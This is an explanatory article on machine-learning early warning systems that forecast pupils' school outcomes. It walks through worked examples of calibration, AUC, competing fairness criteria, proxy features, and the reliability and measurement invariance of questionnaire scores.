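# Fairness and validity of machine-learning forecasts of schoolchildren's performance from social, age and psychological data

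## How schools forecast pupils' results from personal data

Schools and education ministries use statistical models to forecast what marks individual pupils will get, whether they will pass a test, or whether they will finish school on time. The models identify which facts went together with good or bad results in the records of former pupils, then apply those patterns to current pupils. Most models use marks and attendance, and many also use family income, ethnicity, age, or answers to questions about mood and motivation.

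The best-known forecasting tool in schools is the early warning system, which flags pupils who seem likely to fail or drop out so that staff can help them early. Whether its scores mean what staff think they mean and whether they are as accurate for poor pupils as for rich ones are separate questions, but both depend on how the forecasts are made.

### From a record to a label

Ruth, an invented pupil, is starting eighth grade, the last year before American high school. She repeated an early grade, so at fourteen she is older than most of her classmates. She gets free school meals, missed 11% of school days last year and failed mathematics. Her state wants to estimate how likely she is to graduate from high school on time. On-time graduation is the target, and each piece of information about her used in the forecast is a feature.

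The state predicts what will happen to Ruth from what happened to earlier children in her position. Wisconsin did this from 2012 until it took its dashboards offline in October 2023, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* page. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the state built a new model every year for every grade, using the five most recent cohorts old enough to have graduated. For eighth-graders in 2020-21, that meant children who had been in eighth grade between 2011-12 and 2015-16. A forecast for Ruth would therefore reflect schools as they were five to nine years earlier.

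The data form a table with one row for each past pupil. Wisconsin's table had more than 40 features, including race, sex, family income, test scores and the make-up of the school, and a last column recorded whether the pupil graduated on time. Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its forecasts for these pupils match their actual outcomes as closely as possible. The simplest common method, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Wisconsin mostly used combinations of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits pupils on questions such as whether they missed more than a tenth of the year, and the model combines the trees' forecasts. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction describes a program in its software notes that tries dozens of algorithms and keeps the best performer.

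Suppose a model gives Ruth a 0.74 chance of graduating on time. Her teacher will probably see a broader risk category instead. EAB, a consultancy that interviewed school districts and state departments, found that most systems sort pupils into high, medium and low risk, often shown in red, yellow and green. Wisconsin set its threshold at 0.785 for the practical reason that this gave a suitable balance of numbers across the three categories, and it allowed a margin of about 0.03 on either side. Pupils were labelled high risk if their forecast plus the margin fell below the threshold, low risk if their forecast minus the margin stayed above it, and moderate risk otherwise. Ruth's forecast plus the margin is 0.77, so she would be labelled high risk despite having roughly three chances in four of graduating on time.

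### Which facts are personal

Ruth's record combines facts about her schooling with facts about who she is. Free meals are a social feature, as are ethnicity, home language and parents' education or income. Her date of birth gives age features, such as being overage for her grade or, for other pupils, being the youngest in the class. Psychological features are scores for traits or attitudes such as anxiety, self-control or motivation, usually from a questionnaire or a staff rating. Ruth's school has none on file. Her marks, test results, absences and suspensions are school records.

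The boundaries between these kinds of data are not sharp. *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness* (Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as demographic if the school cannot readily change it, which includes age and most social features. It separates these from past performance and from activity, such as taking part in class. A pupil's free time and alcohol consumption fit none of these groups, so it lists them under "other". A postcode is administrative data, but it also works as a proxy, giving the model information about income and perhaps race that nobody supplied directly. A teacher's mark for behaviour is both a school record and one adult's opinion of a child's conduct.

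Early warning systems in American high schools have relied mainly on school records, though some also use personal data. When the U.S. Department of Education surveyed 2,142 public high schools in 2014-15, 92% of those with a system used attendance and 91% used course grades, while 44% used homelessness, 41% limited English and 36% being overage. Schools acted on these personal indicators less often too. Being overage triggered some intervention in 27% of schools with a system, compared with 86% for course grades. The personal data held on a child depended partly on the school, since schools with low graduation rates were about twice as likely as those with high rates to track overage pupils.

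The Department's list of data types had no psychological item, but ten years later the federal education statistics agency asked schools whether their screening tools used "signs or symptoms of mental health or socio-emotional issues" (NCES, 2025). Researchers have also moved towards using psychological data. *Universal Behavior Screening and Early Warning System Indicators in Middle Schools* tested a questionnaire in which pupils rate their own emotional and behavioural symptoms, alongside the usual indicators.

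### From four flags to machine learning

Early warning systems grew out of concern about dropouts in the United States in the early 2000s, and out of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which made schools collect far more data. Perdomo and colleagues date the boom in these systems from two studies in 2007. One, in Chicago, concerned a simple rule that counted ninth-graders as "on track" if they had enough credits to move up to tenth grade and no more than one semester F in a core course. On-track pupils were almost four times more likely to graduate than the rest, according to the UChicago Consortium, which developed the rule. In 2007 the city's schools began a major drive to keep more ninth-graders on track.

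The other study, *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path* (Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver, 2007), followed 12,972 Philadelphia children for eight years from sixth grade. The researchers looked for warning signs in records that schools already kept. About three quarters of the children with a sign had to end up without a diploma from the district, and the sign had to identify roughly a tenth or more of all such children. Attending 80% of days or fewer, failing mathematics, failing English and receiving an out-of-school suspension each met both conditions. A bad behaviour mark narrowly missed the first, at 71%, but half of all future non-graduates had one, so the researchers used it in place of suspension. Together, the final four signs identified 60% of the children who did not graduate within a year of the expected date. These attendance, behaviour and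 coursework indicators became known as the ABCs.

Balfanz and colleagues also examined pupils' race and age. The four flags had 34 times as much explanatory power as race. Only 29% of the 2,406 overage pupils graduated, but the third of them who had none of the other warning signs graduated at the same rate as the whole cohort. Being overage was therefore mostly a proxy for failed courses, bad behaviour marks and missed days. These findings may not apply to every school system.

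 97% of these children went to schools where most pupils were poor, which left family background little room to tell one child from another.

Bowers (2021), in *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school*, reports that he and two colleagues compared 110 published dropout indicators and found that the vast majority predicted dropout no better than a random guess. Chicago's rule was the best of those that used a single year's data, but indicators that tracked a pupil over several terms did better. In one study of more than 5,000 American pupils, those with falling marks and those with low but slowly rising marks together made up a quarter of the sample and over 90% of the dropouts.

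Machine learning then brought personal data back into forecasts, because an algorithm can use dozens of features without adding to teachers' work. Wisconsin's system was an early statewide example. By 2019, Bowers notes, more than 10,000 schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were using a Microsoft application that drew on gender and socio-economic data as well as performance. In 2021, Helsinki was piloting a system that sent weekly questionnaires to vocational students' phones. The newest tools can be quite simple. *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes a free program from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that uses past absences, grade level and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches to estimate the risk of chronic absence from 0 to 100%.

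In the 2014-15 federal survey, 52% of public high schools had an early warning system. The closest recent figure is 62% of all public schools in 2024-25, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), a summary of a later federal survey. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one includes primary schools and NCES asked about any "universal screening tool", giving early warning systems as one of several names for it.

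### One hundred pupils

Suppose a simple model gives only three different forecasts, and that a school waits to see what becomes of 100 pupils.

| Forecast chance of graduating on time | Label | Pupils | Did not graduate on time | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Red | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 80% | Yellow | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 93% | Green | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| All | | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Of the 100 pupils, 20 do not graduate on time, so the base rate, the share of the group with that outcome, is 20%. If the school flags only the 20 red pupils, it flags eight who graduate on time. Those eight are 10% of the 80 pupils who graduate on time (the false positive rate) and 40% of the flagged pupils (the false discovery rate). A vendor could accurately quote the 10% and a critic the 40%.

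The gap between the false discovery rate and the false positive rate depends on the base rate. When failure is common, even an imprecise flag is usually right. In Philadelphia, where 57% of the cohort did not graduate on time, the false discovery rate was only 29%, although the counts that Balfanz and colleagues give imply a false positive rate of about 32%, three times that of the invented model.

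Accuracy also has to be judged against the base rate. Flagging the red pupils gives the right answer for 84 of the 100, while flagging nobody would be right for 80. The think tank's absence tool was right 88 to 92% of the time in tests. For comparison, about 28% of American pupils were chronically absent at the peak in 2021-22, so forecasting "no" for every child in the country would have been right about 72% of the time.

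Calibration compares the forecasts with the results row by row. Of the pupils with a 40% forecast, 8 in 20, or 40%, graduated. The other rows match too, so this model is well calibrated. AUC measures how well the forecasts rank pupils. Pairing each of the 20 pupils who did not graduate with each of the 80 who did gives 1,600 pairs. In 1,088 of them the pupil who did not graduate had the worse forecast, and in 384 the two forecasts were equal. Counting each tie as half gives 1,280 out of 1,600, an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Area Under the Curve (AUC)* (Bowers and Zhou, 2019) cites an American standard for screening tests that treats anything from 0.75 to 0.85 as "partially convincing evidence".

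A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Changing the three forecasts to 20%, 50% and 70% leaves the AUC at 0.80, because the order is the same, but makes every forecast far too low. Giving all 100 pupils a forecast of 80% makes calibration perfect, but it lowers the AUC to 0.5, and the school can't tell from the forecasts which pupils to help.

The school still has to choose a cut-off. If it flags the yellow pupils as well, it catches 16 of the 20 who will not graduate instead of 12, but the false positive rate rises from 10% to 30% and the false discovery rate from 40% to 60%. Some researchers use a formula to choose the cut-off. Wu used Youden's J, which is the share of failing pupils caught minus the false positive rate, to find the best thresholds for absence in the records of 8,891 Boston pupils. In the table, J is 0.5 for either cut-off, so someone still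 has to decide whether catching four more pupils justifies sixteen more false alarms.

### Validity and fairness

Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting and using a score as its users intend. A high AUC is part of that evidence, but it only measures how well the model predicts its target, which may differ from what staff have in mind. In Philadelphia, a child who moved to another district counted as a non-graduate, and such moves and transfers made up 15% of all departures. Balfanz and colleagues counted them this way because many teenagers who transfer after trouble at school later drop out. But a model with that target partly forecasts which children will move house, so a teacher who reads its score as a sign that a child is giving up on school will sometimes be wrong, however accurately the model predicts its target.

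Fairness concerns how a score and its errors fall on different groups. Suppose that 20 of the 80 graduates in the table get free meals, and that six of the eight false alarms are among them. Their false positive rate is 30%, against 3% for the other graduates. The figures in the table don't change, so the evidence that the score forecasts graduation is as good as before, but poor children who go on to graduate are nine times as likely as other graduates to be flagged. A school that flagged 20 pupils at random would, on average, have the same error rates in every group, but its flags would be useless. Fairness also has several definitions, which can conflict even when a score is accurate.

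### What the score is for

How much an error matters depends on what the school does next. Early warning systems are meant to help pupils, and in the 2014-15 survey the usual responses to a flag were a staff meeting (85% of schools with a system) and a meeting with parents (83%). An unnecessary meeting does little harm. Mandatory tutoring, which 61% of schools assigned, takes more of a child's time, and Bowers and Zhou point out that a false alarm also wrongly labels a pupil as at risk. But a child the system misses gets no help from it, which is an argument for a cut-off that flags more pupils when the help is good and the label is discreet.

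Perdomo and colleagues argue that a high-risk label should be a self-negating prophecy, meaning that the school acts on it, the help works and the pupil graduates. That pupil then looks like a false positive in the records, so effective help can make an accurate model look inaccurate.

Some governments use these scores to distribute money, as Nevada does among its schools. A school may receive extra funds for a pupil wrongly flagged as at risk, and it loses funds when an at-risk pupil is missed. Random errors partly cancel out across a large school, but if the forecasts consistently miss one kind of child, the schools where those children are concentrated lose money every year.

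Forecasts matter more to the individual pupil when schools use them to assign tracks, meaning classes or schools of different levels. A child placed in an easier class because of a low forecast may spend years on easier material and then do worse in the final exams, which makes the forecast look correct. The extreme case is using forecasts as grades. When England cancelled its exams in 2020, officials built a statistical model to award grades, and there is no later exam result to check such a forecast against.

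## What fairness can mean, and how background enters a model unasked

Test researchers in the United States tried to define a fair forecast decades before schools began using machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether hiring and admissions tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed, most of it from 1966 to 1976. Several definitions of fairness from that research are identical to those in machine learning today, and the test researchers ran into the same conflicts between them.

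### One line, two groups

A college can forecast students' marks from their test scores by plotting former students' marks against their scores and drawing the straight line that comes closest to the points, called a regression line. In *Test Bias* (1966; journal article 1968), Cleary called a test biased for a group if the forecasts from such a line were consistently too high or too low for its members.

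Suppose a school uses an English-language test at eleven to forecast marks at sixteen. Nine pupils in ten speak English at home, and their final marks average 20 plus 0.6 times the test score. The others speak another language at home. Their English is still improving when they take the test, so they later do better than their scores suggest, and their final marks average 30 plus 0.6 times the score. If both groups have the same distribution of test scores, the line that best fits all the pupils is 21 plus 0.6 times the score. It forecasts a mark of 51 for a child who scores 50. Pupils with that score who speak English at home average 50, so the line over-predicts their marks by 1. The others average 60, so it under-predicts theirs by 9. The average error per child is nine times as large in the smaller group because the larger group mostly determines where the line runs.

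Cleary compared Black and white students' scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, with their marks at three integrated colleges, and found little evidence of bias. Researchers at the time worried mainly about under-prediction, which would keep capable Black applicants out. Temp (1971) paid particular attention to this in *Test Bias*, a study of 13 integrated institutions. But according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later and larger studies found that the SAT over-predicted Black students' marks.

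Whether over-prediction harms anyone depends on what the forecast is for. Too high a forecast may help an applicant gain a place, but in an early warning system it makes a pupil look safer than she is, and she may get no help.

A test can pass Cleary's rule even if one group scores far lower than another, as long as the lower-scoring group also gets correspondingly lower marks later. The rule also relies on those later marks being accurate. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the SAT is biased, but less so than the college marks researchers used to check it.

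### The rival rules of the 1970s

Thorndike, another test researcher, argued in 1971 that fairness is a property of how a test is used, not of the test itself. He wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number in that group who would succeed if selected. If a college admits 80 applicants from a group in which 100 would succeed, it should admit 40 from a group in which 50 would.

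In the same year Darlington expressed the competing rules as correlations, which made them easy to compare. Suppose that group membership correlates 0.2 with the outcome and the test score correlates 0.5 with it. Cleary's rule then gives a correlation of 0.4 between group and test score, and Thorndike's gives 0.2. A third rule, that group should make no difference to the scores of people with the same outcome, gives 0.1. Darlington also listed a rule he called "starkly simple", that group and score should not correlate at all. The formulas assume that the data follow bell-shaped distributions. Under Cleary's rule, the worse a test forecasts the outcome, the more strongly its scores may correlate with group membership and still count as fair. A weak forecast of school results could therefore satisfy the rule while mostly separating rich children from poor ones.

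Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test forecasts perfectly or if the outcome has no correlation with group. In 1973 Cole proposed that a test should select from each group the same share of the people who would succeed. Linn described, but did not endorse, a rule that the people selected from each group should succeed equally often. By 1976 Petersen and Novick had paired each of these rules with a counterpart for the people not selected.

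Then the work on such formulas nearly stopped. Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote that "No generally agreed upon method to determine whether or not a test is fair" had come out of that work. By the mid-1970s several of the researchers had concluded that each formula contained a value judgement, so further statistical work could not settle which to use. From 1981 the federal employment service applied one such judgement by ranking job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, until the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice.

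### The modern criteria

Machine-learning researchers mostly use three families of fairness criteria. Equal flag rates, or statistical or demographic parity, means a tool flags the same share of every group. Equal error rates means that, whatever their group, pupils who will graduate have the same chance of a false alarm and pupils who will not graduate have the same chance of being missed. Calibration within groups means forecasts match results in each group separately, for instance among pupils who get free meals and among those who don't.

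A school that sees only the flags, not the scores behind them, can't check calibration, but it can check whether the flags are right equally often in each group. Linn's rule, now called predictive parity, requires that they are. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can still fail this rule. If most flagged pupils in one group are far beyond the cut-off and most in another are only just beyond it, the flags will be right more often in the first group.

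Much of the public argument has been about COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS answered that its high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were true. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, ratings that were right equally often for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

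### Why the criteria conflict

The reason is arithmetic and applies equally to schools. Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group that does not graduate on time. Let TPR be the share of those pupils that the tool flags, and PPV the share of flagged pupils who do not graduate on time.

In a group of N pupils, p × N will not graduate, and the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N pupils who graduate gives the false positive rate:

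FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ, so different base rates must produce different false positive rates. Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils who get free meals, of whom 29% will not graduate on time, and 1,000 other pupils, of whom 6% will not. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the pupils who will not graduate on time, and 30% of its flags are correct.

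| | Free meals | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 290 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 174 | 36 |
| All flags | 580 | 120 |
| False alarms | 406 | 84 |
| Will graduate on time | 710 | 940 |
| False positive rate | 57% | 9% |

These flags satisfy the rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn. In both groups there are two flags for every future non-graduate, the tool flags the same share of future non-graduates, and the same share of flags are correct. Yet among children who will graduate, those on free meals are more than six times as likely to be flagged as those not on free meals.

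Because the PPV is equal in both groups, an audit that reported only how often flags were right would also miss how little staff learn from a flag on a poorer child. Among pupils on free meals, 29% do not graduate, and the rate among those flagged is barely higher, at 30%. Among the other pupils, 6% do not graduate, so the 30% rate among those flagged is five times as high.

A more accurate tool narrows the gap in percentage points but not in proportion. With a PPV of 60% in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 16% and 3%, still a ratio of more than six to one. If engineers instead improved the tool for pupils on free meals until its false positive rate for them was also 9%, while it still caught 60% of the non-graduates, 73% of the flags on those pupils would be right, against 30% for the others. A teacher who knew this would have good reason to take a flag more seriously if the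 child was poor. If the district instead equalised flag rates by dividing its 700 flags evenly, 350 would go to the better-off group, which has only 60 future non-graduates, so at least 290 would be false alarms.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They wanted calibration within groups and two further conditions: that people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it should too. In the invented district, calibration makes the average forecast risk equal to the base rate, 0.29 for pupils on free meals and 0.06 for the others. Call the average forecast risk of future non-graduates x and that of future graduates y. If x and y are the same in both groups, then

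0.29x + 0.71y = 0.29

0.06x + 0.94y = 0.06

If the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, a model that is certain about every child and always right. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and other solutions exist. Darlington found these two exceptions in 1971. Even a score that only nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect forecasts or nearly equal base rates. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also covers a teacher who forecasts from experience.

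A school therefore has to decide which inequality matters more, and the answer depends on what it does with the pupils it flags. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers only cases in which a high-risk rating brings a stricter penalty, and she notes that some courts use risk scores to offer help. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of college forecasts, makes the same distinction for students. A model that predicts worse results for students from racial minorities is unfair by one statistical definition, but those students may gain if the college uses it to distribute financial aid. If flagged pupils get tutoring, fairness depends most on the share of struggling pupils that the tool misses in each group. If they are moved to a lower track, the 406 false alarms among the poorer children matter more, because the school would be holding back most of those who would have graduated.

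### How a deleted fact comes back

Many people's first idea is to leave race and income out of the model. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, call this "fairness under unawareness", under which a model counts as fair if it does not explicitly use the protected attribute.

Suppose that 90% of better-off children and 60% of poor children graduate on time, and that nothing else affects graduation. In a northern postcode 80% of the children are poor, and in a southern one 20% are. A model that has both income and postcode gives all the weight to income, because postcode adds no further information. If the school then deletes income and refits the model, the model will use postcode instead. It will forecast a 66% chance of graduating on time for every northern child and 84% for every southern child, which are the average rates in the two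 postcodes.

After the deletion, poor children still get lower forecasts on average, 70% against 80% for better-off children, because most of them live in the north. About a third of the original 30-point gap remains. The forecasts also become less accurate for individuals. A better-off child in the north drops from 90% to 66%, and a poor child in the south rises from 60% to 84%, so the child who needs help is now less likely to be flagged. This happens without anyone intending it, because fitting puts weight on whatever helps to forecast the target, and postcode helps only because it stands in for income.

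Other features can also reveal a pupil's background. In *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues give the example of a school's name, which reveals a pupil's sex if the school is for girls only. One of their datasets covers 12,411 Colombian engineering students from 3,735 schools, little more than three per school, so the school variable can reveal in some detail where a student comes from. A discipline record depends on both what a child did and which children staff choose to punish. A pupil who is old for her grade may have failed a year, or may have arrived from another country and started late.

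Marks and attendance are harder to deal with, because they reflect background for reasons that also affect the outcome. Cohausz and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A student with little money may have to take a job and travel a long way, which leaves less time for studying, and one whose family does not know the system may not know whom to ask for help. An instructor may also treat some students worse, either directly in marking or indirectly, because those students notice and give up. Much of this already affects the earlier results that a model uses to forecast the next one. Removing every feature with some trace of background would therefore remove most of the information the forecast relies on. As a compromise, Cohausz and colleagues recommend dropping features that point to background and are not directly about study, while keeping marks and activity.

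Two other definitions are meant to avoid the problem. Individual fairness means that similar pupils get similar forecasts, but somebody has to define "similar". A fourteen-year-old with 11% absence because she looks after her brother may or may not be similar to one who skips lessons. Counterfactual fairness means that a child's forecast would be the same if her race or sex had been different. To check this, a researcher needs a causal model of what else in her life would have changed, which the records alone do not supply.

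### Testing for a proxy

The simplest check is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. If it does much better than chance, those features still contain information about the attribute, but this does not show how much that information affects the forecast.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests the forecast itself for discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not capture something it is not meant to measure. A score for academic promise may correlate somewhat with race simply because opportunities are unequal, and Coston does not count that as a failure. The model fails if its score predicts race at least as well as it predicts academic success.

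The test starts with pupils or students whose outcomes are known. Using data set aside for the purpose, the researcher converts the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, such as a good first-year mark or being white. For every person, she measures how far each probability was from the actual outcome and ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. If race usually ranks worse than the legitimate outcomes, by more than chance would explain, the model passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

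Coston tried this on American law-school data. The model used only an admissions test score and undergraduate marks to predict whether a student's first-year marks would be above the median. It passed for gender but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

That 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in these data are white. An uninformative score, converted by the test's method, would give every student a 93% chance of being white, which is nearly right for the 93% who are. It would also give every student a 50% chance of above-median marks, which is never close to the actual outcome. Race could therefore come out as the best-predicted outcome for about nine students in ten even if the score contained no information about it. Coston's conversion step puts each outcome on its own calibrated scale, but it doesn't make a lopsided outcome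 as hard to guess as an even one. Comparing each prediction with a guess from the base rate would be a better test.

AUC does not have this weakness, because it depends only on how well the score ranks people. The law-school score had an AUC of 0.63 for first-year marks, 0.76 for passing the bar exam, 0.50 for gender and 0.89 for race. It separated white from non-white students much better than it separated strong from weak ones, although neither race nor anything obviously like it was a feature. The dataset lacks some records, mainly of non-white applicants, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a model can reflect students' background even when it uses only test scores and marks.

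Coston also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover race from the model's internal data and the model is adjusted until that becomes difficult. The correlation between score and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, but the model still did not pass. A worthless score might not pass either, so this does not show that adversarial training failed.

### Whether to give the model race or income

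If background enters a model even when it is left out, it may be better to include it openly. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that hiding race from a model can harm the people this is meant to protect. They think concern for fairness should affect how people use the forecast, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, but not how they build it.

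The argument depends on features meaning different things in different groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a firm whose managers rate salesmen sensibly but, out of prejudice, give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model that isn't told each person's sex treats all the ratings alike and forecasts poor sales for the women, whereas one that is told can learn that the ratings predict nothing for women and ignore them. Similarly, if staff suspend Black pupils for things they overlook in white pupils, a suspension is a weaker sign of trouble for a Black pupil, and only a model that includes race can allow for that.

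The same work reports a test on American survey data covering 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges. The researchers simulated admissions using forecasts of college marks, and in each simulation let 14% of the admitted class have marks below 2.75 on the American four-point scale. When the model did not use race, 7% of the admitted students were Black. Adjusting the data so that both groups had the same average school record raised this to 11%, and including race raised it to 19%. The model without race had ranked some Black students among the most likely to get low marks when they were among the least likely, because school results predicted college results differently for the two groups.

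This is good evidence that a blind model can rank people badly, but weaker evidence that including race generally helps the disadvantaged group. The simulation selected Black and white students from separate lists, which many institutions could not legally do. The Black sample was small, and the data covered only people who had already got into college. Where a single regression line for all groups over-predicts one group's marks, as later studies found for the SAT, including race lowers that group's forecasts. Fewer of its members would then get places under a single cut-off, though more would get help under an early warning system.

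Cohausz and colleagues argue against including demographic features. Records of past pupils reflect how those pupils were treated, and a model that includes ethnicity can carry the effects of that treatment into its predictions for new pupils. If a teacher favoured one group, its members have better marks, and the model is more likely to flag everyone else. Small groups are at particular risk. If only one student in the data has children and that student fails, a model may treat having children as a sign of failure. They also found that demographic features add little accuracy once a model has marks or activity data, so there would be little benefit to weigh against these risks.

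Even if the forecasts are accurate, one can also object that two pupils with the same marks, attendance and conduct would get different forecasts because one is poor or Black. Their parents may accept this if the forecast brings extra tutoring, but it is hard to see how a school could defend the difference to them if the forecast decides which class the children join.

Which side is right in a particular case depends largely on whether the prejudice affects the features or the target. Suppose teachers take five marks off one group's work for no good reason. If those marks are a feature and the target is an anonymous exam, a model that includes group can add the five marks back. If the marks are the target, the same model will subtract five from every member of the group, more exactly than a model without group could. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues' advice is therefore safest where the target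 is trustworthy.

A protected attribute left out of the model is still worth keeping in the records, because nobody can calculate false positive rates by group without it. Wang and colleagues describe ways to estimate group membership from other data, but warn that a poor estimate can make bias look larger or smaller than it is.

### When the target is biased

St George's, a medical school in Britain, once used an algorithm trained on its own past admissions decisions. According to Coston, the algorithm reproduced those decisions too closely, screening out women and applicants from racial minorities, and the school withdrew it. The stated aim was to find good medical students, but the algorithm was trained to predict which applicants earlier selectors would have favoured.

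School marks can have the same defect, and none of the fairness criteria will reveal it, because all of them except equal flag rates use the recorded outcome as the truth. Two groups of pupils might know exactly the same amount, yet teachers fail 10% of one group and 20% of the other. A model that forecasts these results perfectly makes no errors in either group and is perfectly calibrated, so it meets every condition in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem. It also flags children in the harshly marked group at twice the rate. The equal flag rates criterion would detect that difference, but not whether prejudice caused it.

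A gap in results between groups does not prove that the target is biased. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* distinguishes data that measure reality wrongly from data that accurately record real inequality. Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to be poor, and it would be surprising if that had no effect on what children learn. If pupils have learned less because they had fewer chances, a low forecast may be accurate, and changing it would only hide their need for help. But when teachers mark down pupils who have learned as much as others, a low forecast understates what those pupils have learned, even if it matches their records.

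To tell these apart, a school needs a second measure of the same thing. It can compare teachers' marks with anonymously marked exams, or train the model on each and see whether the gap between groups changes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* proposes that employers similarly compare the disparities produced by the chosen outcome with those that other recorded outcomes would produce. If the gap shrinks when exams replace teachers' marks, the reason may be prejudice in marking, or it may be that the marks cover things the exam leaves out, such as homework and effort in class, on which the groups may really differ.

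## Whether age and psychological measures mean the same for every child

A forecast can be wrong for a group of pupils because its target is biased, and also because a feature measures something different in that group. A model treats a self-control score of 3 the same way whichever school the pupil attends and whoever filled in the form. But that score depends on how the child understood the questions and whom she compared herself with, whereas a day's absence is much the same event everywhere. Even the same age can mean different things for different pupils.

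### What a questionnaire score contains

Psychologists usually measure traits with self-report scales, in which pupils rate statements about themselves. On the Short Grit Scale, which measures persistence towards long-term goals, pupils rate eight statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" from 1 (not like me at all) to 5 (very much like me). The scorer reverses the ratings of negative statements, so that a high number always means more grit, and then averages all eight ratings.

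Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pupils and not from chance. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how closely the answers agree. For k items with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

West, Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *Promise and Paradox*, gave the grit scale and three others to 1,368 eighth-graders in Boston. Grit had an alpha of 0.64, which implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.18. The typical chance error is the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of (1 − alpha), or 0.6 standard deviations for grit. A child whose true grit is average would therefore score more than 0.6 standard deviations from the average about one time in three. The self-control scale had an alpha of 0.83 and a typical error of 0.41 standard deviations.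 Alpha doesn't reflect errors that shift all of a child's answers in the same direction, as a bad week might.

Scores contain far more chance error in some places than in others. The OECD's *Social and Emotional Skills for Better Lives*, which covers a 2023 survey of pupils in several countries and cities, treats an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable. Alpha was below 0.7 in 47 of the 225 results (one for each skill in each place). In Delhi, it was below 0.7 for all fifteen skills, ranging from 0.40 for energy to 0.69 for curiosity.

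Differences in a scale's reliability matter when a school uses a model developed elsewhere. Chance error reduces the slope between scores and later marks in proportion to the scale's reliability. If developers fit a model where alpha is 0.8 and a school uses it where alpha is 0.4, the weight on that trait will be twice what it should be, even if the trait matters equally in both places. The school's forecasts will then vary with differences in scores that are mostly chance error.

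### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in every group. Researchers test this by describing each answer with an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + chance error

The intercept is the expected answer from a pupil whose trait level is zero, usually set at the average of one group. The loading is how much the expected answer rises as the trait rises. The weakest level, configural invariance, requires only that the same items group together into the same traits. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare relationships, such as whether self-control is more strongly linked to good marks among girls than among boys. Researchers can compare the scores themselves only with scalar invariance, which requires equal intercepts as well.

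Suppose boys with average emotional control typically answer 3.5 to "I stay calm under pressure" and girls with the same control answer 3.1. If the loadings are equal, the item has metric but not scalar invariance. A rule that flags scores below 3.3 would flag these girls but not the boys. A system that applies one rule to every child therefore needs scalar invariance, though a model that includes sex could learn to correct for the gap.

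Researchers run the test by forcing the loadings, and then the intercepts, to be equal across groups and measuring how much worse the equations fit. They commonly accept a drop of up to 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit.

In the OECD survey, all fifteen scales reached metric but not scalar invariance across places. Between boys and girls, ten reached scalar invariance, including self-control, persistence and responsibility, but emotional control, stress resistance, empathy, energy and curiosity did not. Only five scales reached scalar invariance between the survey's age groups. Self-control was not one of them, so a ten-year-old's self-control score is not directly comparable with a fifteen-year-old's. Fitting a separate model for each grade, as Wisconsin did, avoids this particular problem.

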